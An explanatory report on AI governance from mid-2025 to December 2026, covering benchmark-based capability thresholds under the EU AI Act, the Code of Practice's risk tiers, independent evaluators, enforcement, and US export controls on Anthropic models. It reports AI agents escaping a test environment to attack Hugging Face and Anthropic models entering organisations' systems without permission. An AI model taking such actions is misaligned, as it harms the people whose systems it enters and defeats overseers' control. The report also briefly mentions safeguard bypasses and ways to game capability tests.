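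The method was demonstrated on 33 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour to answer. MATH-level-5 has the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. Each score is the share of correct answers, from 0 to 1.

The regulator first standardises the results, because models' scores are more spread out on some tests than on others. It subtracts the benchmark's average from each result and divides the difference by a measure of the spread. Each model then becomes a point with four coordinates.

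Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these points are most spread out, called the first principal component. A model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, so this direction runs roughly from weak models to strong ones. A model's score is its position along this direction. In the demonstration, this score accounted for 69% of the variation in the standardised results.

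Converted back to ordinary benchmark results, the calculation is:

score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Here M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G its result on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

Once the results are standardised, the four tests count almost equally. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight in the equation because the models' results varied least on that test, so each point on it counts for more. A model of average ability among the 33 scores about 0, and one with perfect results scores 4.90.

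The regulator sets the threshold by choosing a reference model that should only just count as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and his co-authors used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an example. Its score is 0.99 with the full weights, or 0.98 with the rounded ones above. The table applies the equation to two invented models.

| Benchmark | Model A: result | Model A: contribution | Model B: result | Model B: contribution |
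|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 72% | 1.87 | 70% | 1.82 |
| GPQA-diamond | 50% | 1.64 | 41% | 1.34 |
| MATH-level-5 | 60% | 1.38 | 50% | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 88% | 1.74 | 85% | 1.68 |
| Constant | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Score | | 1.38 | | 0.74 |

Model A is above the threshold and Model B is below it. Model B would cross the threshold if it scored eight percentage points higher on GPQA-diamond, which means answering about 16 more of the 198 questions correctly.

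### The choice of reference model

Nine of the 33 real models score at least as high as GPT-4o. One is DeepSeek-V3, which scores 1.83 although its training used only a third of the computation in the EU's limit, so the score identifies efficient models that a compute limit misses. Llama 3.1 405B, whose training used nearly four times the limit, scores 0.52, which is below GPT-4o's score.

That result depends heavily on the reference model. The study notes that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice by July 2025. If the regulator had chosen o1-preview, an early version of o1 that scores 2.79, only o1-preview and o3-mini would have qualified. DeepSeek-V3 would not have qualified under either measure.

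The choice of statistical method matters much less than the choice of reference model, which the study leaves to the enforcement authority. Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest a simpler version with roughly equal weights, and a plain average of the four results puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. The regulator could use the average and lose almost nothing, and companies and courts would find it much easier to understand.

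Some of the data are clearly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranks 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has a score of 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly higher than o1-preview. This may be one of the missing results the researchers estimated statistically. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept and say a real version would need much more rigour. A mistake like the one with DeepSeek-R1 would there exempt a leading developer from its duties.

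### How screening can miss a strong model

The full proposal has six benchmarks. The two additional ones test whether a model can work as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in many steps. In SWE-Bench-verified, the model must fix faults in real software, and in MLE-Bench it must build machine learning systems. Both are expensive to run, so the study proposes using subsets of them and screening out weak models first.

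A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests and does not count as having high-impact capabilities. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%. Only models that pass this stage take the other tests and receive a total score. All three percentages are illustrative.

The screening can contradict the score. Suppose a developer has concentrated on science, mathematics and programming, and its model gets 64% on MMLU-Pro, 70% on GPQA-diamond, 90% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval. Its score would be:

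(2.60 × 0.64) + (3.27 × 0.70) + (2.30 × 0.90) + (1.98 × 0.95) − 5.25 = 2.65

This score is far above GPT-4o's 0.99 and higher than that of OpenAI's o1-mini. But the model fails the first test by one point, so its total is not calculated.

None of the 33 models falls into this gap, since all nine that reach GPT-4o's score also pass the screens. A regulator could easily avoid the problem by calculating the four-test score for every model and screening models only for the two agent tests, because HumanEval is as easy to run as the other question tests.

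### Stability near the line

The researchers checked how much the ranking depends on their data by removing benchmarks and comparing the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Removing any one of the four benchmarks gave a tau between 0.91 and 0.93, which means that 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. Removing two gave a tau between 0.80 and 0.88.

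Random noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points gave a tau of 0.91. The method also needed few models. Tau averaged 0.98 with 20 of the 33 models removed at random, and was still 0.81 with only three left. The study concludes that the score is robust enough for practical use, though it calls this analysis preliminary too.

These tests measure the order of the whole list, most of which has no legal importance. A provider needs to know which side of the threshold its model falls on. Mistral Large, just below GPT-4o, scores 0.94 and would have crossed the threshold with less than two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond, a difference that chance alone can produce. A useful further test would repeat the perturbations and count how many models cross the threshold.

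### Companies that want a low score

The study proposes several defences against providers that train a model to do badly on the chosen tests or run the tests with poor prompts and tools. The regulator would specify the procedure for the question tests. The model would reason step by step without first seeing worked examples, and for most of these tests the provider would report the average of three runs. For the agent tests, the model would have to be given at least a command line, the programming language Python and a tool for editing code.

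Providers would not be allowed to train on the test questions, either to raise or lower the score. The researchers expect statistical checks or whistleblowers to expose violations. The regulator could also keep some questions hidden. If the regulator used the provider's stated method and got a substantially better result, the regulator's result would count.

The last rule is probably the most effective, but it needs a regulator that can run the tests. According to its September overview, the Commission plans a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models before they reach the market, and expects the new capacity to be operational by 2027. Until then, the study's proposal relies partly on reputation, since a low score makes a model look bad to customers. The screening weakens this defence because a provider could do badly on MMLU-Pro alone and still advertise excellent results in programming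 and mathematics.

A company may also improve a model after testing it. The Commission treats all the versions that one provider develops from the same large pretraining run as a single model. One version might score below a capability threshold and go on sale, and a successor with more reinforcement learning might score above it three months later. The regulator would have to specify which improvements require a new test.

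### Saturated benchmarks

The study recommends reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the test procedures every six months, and replacing any saturated benchmark. A benchmark is saturated, under the study's definition, when the three best models score within one percentage point of the highest possible score. The regulator may lower that maximum if the answer key contains errors.

HumanEval was probably saturated by May 2025. By early 2026 the best models solved nearly all of MATH-level-5 and scored more than 90% on GPQA-diamond and about 90% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the remaining errors come from faulty questions, so as of December 2026 none of these four tests separates the leading models well. The best models solved about 80% of SWE-Bench-verified at the end of 2025 and have since become much better at software engineering tasks, so it is probably nearly saturated too.

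Under the equation, a model with 90% on MMLU-Pro, 92% on GPQA-diamond, 98% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval scores 4.27. This is only 0.63 below the maximum, so the scores of all better models would fall within a range less than a third of the distance between GPT-4o and o3-mini. A regulator could not use the equation to find the most advanced models, as the Act's definition requires, but could still use it to identify models well behind the leaders, for example when a provider contests the presumption.

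New benchmarks would require new weights and a new scale, so a score of 0.99 would no longer be meaningful. To keep the same threshold, the regulator would have to run the old reference model on the new tests. This may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model, so the regulator should secure lasting access to any model it chooses as a reference.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, avoids some of these problems. It jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so models tested on different benchmarks can appear on one scale. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks without starting again, and the scale has no maximum.

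Epoch AI reported in its brief of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points more than the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a regulator can treat a model 14 points behind the leader as about a year behind.

The index would still need changes before it could serve as a legal threshold. New results for other models or benchmarks can alter a model's estimated score, so a provider might cross the threshold without changing its model. A private research group also decides which tests to include. The Commission could solve both problems by running its own version and fixing each model's score on a set date.

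### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested a very different measure of progress, perplexity, which was an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

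Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16 to two successive correct tokens, its perplexity over them is 8, the same as if it had chosen each time among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

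This measure has advantages for a regulator because it needs no exam questions and the result does not depend on clever prompts or on how many attempts the model gets. Developers can also track it during pretraining and stop before they reach a limit.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

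GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, roughly a year and a half of progress at the recent pace, but they predicted text almost equally well after pretraining. A limit on perplexity would barely have distinguished them, which supports the first objection. It would also have let companies make all their further gains through reinforcement learning, which is Kaplan's third objection.

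A developer could easily game the measure by averaging the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same tiny probability. The probability of each correct token would fall by about half, and perplexity would nearly double. But the most likely next token would stay the same, so a user who always took that token would get exactly the same text. An inspector with access to the model could discover this trick, but the developer might have subtler ones.

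Companies that trust one another could use perplexity to pace their pretraining. But if it triggered legal duties, it would be as open to manipulation as benchmarks are, and it would miss much of what reinforcement learning adds. The Act's compute count at least includes the operations used for reinforcement learning.

### General ability or specific dangers

All these measures estimate general ability, but governments fear more specific harms. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. A regulator could test directly for the abilities that create these risks and base duties on the results, as the US government does with its classified benchmark for cyberattacks.

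One argument for basing the threshold on general ability comes from the Act itself. Recital 111 states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", and that benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. A general score may also give warning of dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and it is inexpensive to obtain. The JRC study suggests using only part of any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days to set up and run.

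Tests for specific dangers require specialists and, often, questions that are kept secret. They can also understate the danger if the model has learned to refuse harmful requests. Under the Commission's guidance, safeguards do not change a model's classification, so testers would need a version of the model without them. Mathematics problems do not raise this difficulty because they are not harmful requests.

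But a general score can miss a specialised model. A company might train a model of middling ability further on virology, so that it gives better advice on dangerous viruses than the leading models. Its results on MMLU-Pro or HumanEval would hardly change. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that programming tests are no use for assessing biological abilities, and leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models by systemic risk at all.

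General ability is the better basis for deciding which providers must look for dangers, because measuring it takes few resources and does not require the regulator to predict every threat, while specific tests are better for deciding what precautions a model needs. The Act already follows roughly this order, since it first classifies models as having systemic risk and then requires their providers to assess particular risks. The Scientific Panel's alerts are the natural safeguard for specialised models below the threshold, but somebody has to test a model before the panel can know that it is dangerous.

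### A moving line or a fixed one

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests a threshold that rises as those models improve. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice took this view, writing in a statement in *AI Act Documents* that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. The JRC study also predicts that the threshold will rise, so that some models lose their status at each update.

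On the Epoch index, for example, the rule might cover every model within 14 points of the best. With the best model at 174, the threshold would be 160, and a model at 165 would have the extra duties. Once a competitor reached 180, after about five months at the recent pace, the threshold would rise to 166 and the model at 165 would no longer have those duties.

A moving threshold keeps the number of covered providers small and focuses the AI Office on the newest models, whose dangers people understand least. An older model may also add little risk once better models are available, and defenders can use the better models too.

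That argument assumes that criminals can use the better models as easily as the older one. But the law will still require safeguards on the leading models, while the provider of the older model may drop its own. Somebody who wants help with a weapon would then choose the older model, which is still as capable as it was before competitors released better ones.

A fixed threshold avoids this, but it covers more models every year, eventually including cheap ones from small companies. Some dangers also diminish as society adapts, such as when software makers have repaired the faults that an older model can find. A fixed threshold would therefore also need occasional revision, based on evidence about the danger instead of the leading models' scores.

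It would be better to use a moving threshold for general ability and fixed thresholds for the gravest specific dangers. The Commission could introduce the moving threshold under Article 51(3), which lets it supplement the benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. Fixed thresholds would fit the Act less easily, because even a designation requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission would have to argue that a model able to help cause a catastrophe meets the "impact" test, however old the model is.

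Even a threshold updated every six months would be hard to keep current, because the Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another three. If the Commission had to adopt a new act for each update, one threshold might take effect just as the next was due. The Commission could avoid this by putting the method and a formula for the threshold in the delegated act, and publishing only the new test results every six months.

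## Safety tests of models with systemic risk in the EU, July 2025 to December 2026

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security. It gives no figures for any of them. The Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies much of the detail, but it too lets the provider decide which test results are too dangerous. But unlike the seller of a CV screener, a developer that follows the Code must send its limits and results to the AI Office, and must normally also let outsiders test the model.

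### From a list of risks to a decision

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs the chapter on safety and security commits to following all its steps. The first is to write a policy, which *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls a Safety and Security Framework. It explains how the company will assess its models, which risks it will accept and what precautions it will take as the models become more dangerous. The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model in the EU. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

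The company then identifies the model's risks. Every signatory must consider four: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful people. It must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each risk could cause harm.

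Next, the company tests the model, using methods that range from sets of questions to "uplift studies", which typically compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The appendices, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require testers to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and 20 business days is enough time for most tests under the Code. The company must also run lighter, often automated tests during development, at points it chooses in advance.

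To judge the results, the company defines "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four compulsory risks. A tier is a level of danger, described mainly by what the model can do. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so that the company has already planned its response if the next model is more dangerous. The company must also leave a safety margin in case the testers missed something or the safeguards fail.

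The company may go on developing or selling the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model or take it off the market.

The Code also covers who in the company makes these judgments, and suggests that the executive who monitors the risks should not also run research or product development. The European Commission's October report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), finds that this part of the commitment most needs clarification, and gives providers a detailed checklist.

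### A tier for cyberattacks

Suppose a model reaches a company's tier for cyberattacks if it can take over a simulated corporate network, without human help, in at least 10 of 20 attempts. To leave a safety margin, the company will act at 6 successes. Under its Framework, only vetted customers may then use the model, and the company must monitor their use for signs of an attack.

Before release, the testers take a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests and give it hacking tools. It takes over the network 7 times, so the company cannot offer the model to the public and prepares to sell it only to vetted security firms. A second team then tries to trick the version with safeguards into carrying out the same attack and succeeds once in 20 attempts. The company judges the remaining risk acceptable and records its reasons.

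A competitor might set its tier at 16 takeovers and take extra precautions only from 13. If its model also scored 7, it could release the model to everyone without those precautions. The Code requires the competitor to explain why its tier keeps the risk acceptable, and the AI Office may find the explanation unconvincing, but there is no official figure that would show either company to be wrong.

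The numerical threshold a company sets for its own risk tier has only indirect legal force. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks, and signatories rely on the Code to show that they have done so. A signatory that ignores its own tier breaks the Code and loses its main evidence of compliance. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

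Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, resemble the first company's. Anthropic gave access only to selected, vetted partners, to limit misuse and give defenders time to prepare. Mondaq describes this as the kind of staged access the Code recommends, but does not say whether the model had reached a particular tier in Anthropic's Framework.

Besides limiting who uses a model, a signatory must protect it from theft. It must plan for "non-state" attackers, including a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This duty does not apply if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little. As open-weight models improve, companies can therefore drop these protections for their older models.

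### Reports, incidents and forecasts

The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report gives the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the results of all relevant tests and how the testers obtained them. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use the samples to see, for instance, whether a model failed because a task was too hard or because its tools did not work. The company may withhold information only if national security law requires it to. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version with its main reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

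A company must keep the report current and, for its most capable models, update it at least every six months, with a few exceptions. If a planned change, such as more reinforcement learning or new tools, would seriously undermine the company's earlier reasoning, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. These rules partly solve the problem of models that improve after testing, though the company decides whether a change is serious enough to require a new assessment.

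The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are shorter. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed later that month that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during tests. The reporting duty covers a model's whole life, including development, so the five-day deadline would apply if these were serious breaches as the Code defines them. A Commission spokesman said it was in close contact with both companies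 but gave no details.

The Code also asks companies to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability for each date, and must explain their assumptions. These forecasts would give the AI Office time to prepare tests before a dangerous model exists. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included a section for these forecasts in a template Framework for companies.

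Companies may base their forecasts on estimates they produce jointly. The Signatory Taskforce, in which the AI Office and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code, is the obvious place to do this. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Taskforce discussed safety measures and the management of systemic risk on 17 July 2026. A joint forecast would be hard while each company defines its own tiers, because "the next tier" could mean a different ability at each company. The Taskforce would first need a common description of the abilities to be forecast.

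### Independent evaluators

Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it with their own staff. These evaluators may not depend on the signatory financially or operationally, and the signatory may not control their conclusions. They must have the same kind of access, information and time as the signatory's own testers.

Under one of two exceptions, a company does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has gone through the full process or was on the market before the Code was published. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of the specific risk, apart from minor increases that do not add materially to the danger. This spares evaluators from testing many near-copies. But the new model can apparently serve as the reference for the next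 one, so minor increases could add up to a large one that no outsider has examined.

The other exception is for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Some such exception is reasonable because few organisations have the necessary skills. However, the company itself judges who is qualified, so the AI Office should ask to see the applications the company rejected.

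After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not punish them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

Two leading developers have recently let evaluators work more closely with them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

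In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Evaluators with employee-like access can learn things that no finished test would show, such as whether the company's staff doubted a result. They also depend on the company's goodwill, since a company that dislikes a report may not renew the arrangement. The Code's 30-day limit protects people who test models already on the market, so an embedded evaluator studying an unreleased model has to rely mainly on an agreement with the company. The redactions matter less to the AI Office than to the public, because the Office receives the company's own test results in full.

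### When the AI Office tests a model itself

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to show whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may first talk to the provider about its internal tests. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

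The European Commission can demand extensive access to a model. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, mentions source code, model weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. A notified body can access the trained model only as a last resort, while the Commission just has to show that the access suits the purpose of its evaluation.

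The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the provider could see the test questions and train its next model on them.

Finding independent experts may be harder than getting access. The Commission must take into account any contracts an expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. METR's agreement with OpenAI would therefore count against it, although that work is also a reason to want METR's help. The Commission can draw up a list of approved experts through a public call, or directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel.

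The panel can also prompt an evaluation by issuing a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 90*). An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*), which means 31 of 60. The alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not oblige it to.

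In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily block a model's release without first opening formal proceedings. It can do this if the model threatens serious damage, for example to health, and the provider appears at first examination to have broken the Act. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

### The Code's legal standing

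Following the Code gives providers no presumption of conformity and, by the Code's own terms, is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The European Commission's *Article 53* lets providers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard covers the same duties, and Article 55 has a similar provision. No such standard is in preparation, so the Code will probably remain the main guide for years.

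Signing the Code still has practical value. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so signatories know roughly what the Commission will ask of them. A company that has not signed must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

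The European Commission says signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time. A company whose new model reached an inconvenient risk tier could therefore leave, but Article 55 would still apply, and leaving then would make an investigation more likely.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The requests showed that it now expected companies to have their documents ready. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55.

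Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and divides them into two sets. One set, sent to companies that included developers of some of the most advanced models, covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office.

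Reports conflict about the number of companies involved. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq's account is more plausible, because the chapter's drafters expected the systemic-risk duties to cover only about 5 to 15 providers.

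The Commission has not published the recipients' names or their answers. A request does not imply that a company has broken the law, and by early December the Commission did not appear to have opened formal proceedings or an Article 92 evaluation. Asking for documents first is sensible because they may contain the answer and cost far less than a test. But the summer's incidents gave the Office a strong reason to investigate systemic risk directly, and it can do so without first finding the documents insufficient.

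The AI Office may not yet be able to test the most advanced models well. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure environments to test these models itself. The Commission has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract for evaluating AI agents. The Office has appointed a scientific adviser to support testing and opened a whistleblower channel, which the chapter's drafters had recommended.

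Staff numbers are another limit. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office has 145 staff, 38 of whom work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. The chapter's drafters wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

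### Who should set the tiers

Companies have good arguments for setting their own tiers. They know their models best, and the tests change faster than officials can rewrite rules. If the Commission published one official test, developers could train their models to do badly on it, whereas a company that wants accurate results can keep changing its questions. The Code also allows new methods that are at least as safe and more efficient. Some companies object even to the present arrangement. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

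These arguments are stronger for the choice of tests than for the choice of limits. Knowing a model well helps a company find out what it can do, but does not qualify the company to decide how much risk of a major cyberattack Europeans should accept, especially when a lower limit would reduce its sales. Competition may also lead a company with a strict limit to raise it after a rival releases an equally dangerous model. The Code does not forbid this, but requires the company to record the change and explain it to the AI Office.

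Civil society groups have mainly pressed the Office to use its existing powers. In a letter before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to act "with confidence and resolve" and to impose penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. She warned it not to neglect biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

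Strict enforcement would help most against companies that ignore their own Frameworks, and less against those that follow a lax one, because there is no official limit to enforce.

The Commission could set minimum tiers for the four risks that companies must assess and let companies adopt stricter ones. It has so few safety staff that it would struggle to do this for all four at once, and companies might relax their own limits if a minimum were badly chosen. Cyberattacks are the best place to start because testers can see whether a model has broken into a system, but they cannot safely let it help with a real biological attack.

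The Office already receives the signatories' Frameworks, so it can compare their cyber tiers now and ask the company with the laxest tier to justify it. It could also ask all signatories to run the same test alongside their own and report the results. The Office would then have evidence from several companies on which to base a minimum by the Code's first review, which is due by July 2027.

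## Export controls and government testing of AI models in the United States, June to December 2026

Under the EU's code of practice, each company decides how good at cyberattacks a model must be before it needs extra precautions. In June 2026 President Trump made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for a similar decision in the United States. Ten days later, well before the NSA's threshold was due, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

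### A classified threshold and a voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

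The order told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers, so crossing the threshold creates no legal duty. A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the public may wait longer than that.

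The early access is meant to give defenders a head start. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, which may include covered models, and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software faults.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority, and that the order invoked none.

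### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic that required the company to get a licence before exporting its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or letting any foreign person use them. Foreign persons included Anthropic's own employees in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

This was an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without publication. BIS had used one to stop Nvidia's H20 sales to China in April 2025. According to National Law Review, the only public record of that letter was a filing Nvidia made for its investors.

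Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21pm Washington time. The company could legally have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

The two sides disagree about how serious the problem behind the controls was. Someone, reportedly Amazon, had shown the government a way round Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the method made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

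Anthropic said the method was narrow. The demonstration it had seen found a few minor, known faults, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any trick. Outside testers, including the US and British governments, had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a method that worked broadly. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant, so recalling models over one narrow weakness would stop nearly every new release.

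Testers could have narrowed this dispute by giving the same software to GPT-5.5 and to Fable with its safeguards bypassed, then counting the serious faults each model found. Neither side appears to have published such a test. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it did not rest on formal testing or an agreed threshold, which the NSA still had seven weeks to produce.

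The government's motives were harder to judge because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Rozenshtein cites reports that officials did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

### The return of Fable and the launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos but left the requirement for Fable in place. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), access to both models resumed on 1 July. National Law Review reports that Fable returned with additional safeguards and that only approved American institutions could use Mythos.

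OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the same day as the second letter. At the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the programme is now voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June.

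They are largely right about companies that sell closed models worldwide. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best models overnight. The threat is weaker against developers of open-weight models, because the government cannot recall weights that are already online.

### Whether a model is controlled technology

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds given in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is § 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for a specific export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

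On either ground, the model has to be something BIS can control. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, as a blueprint is necessary to build an engine. The letter did not identify any item that Fable or Mythos was necessary to develop, produce or use. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

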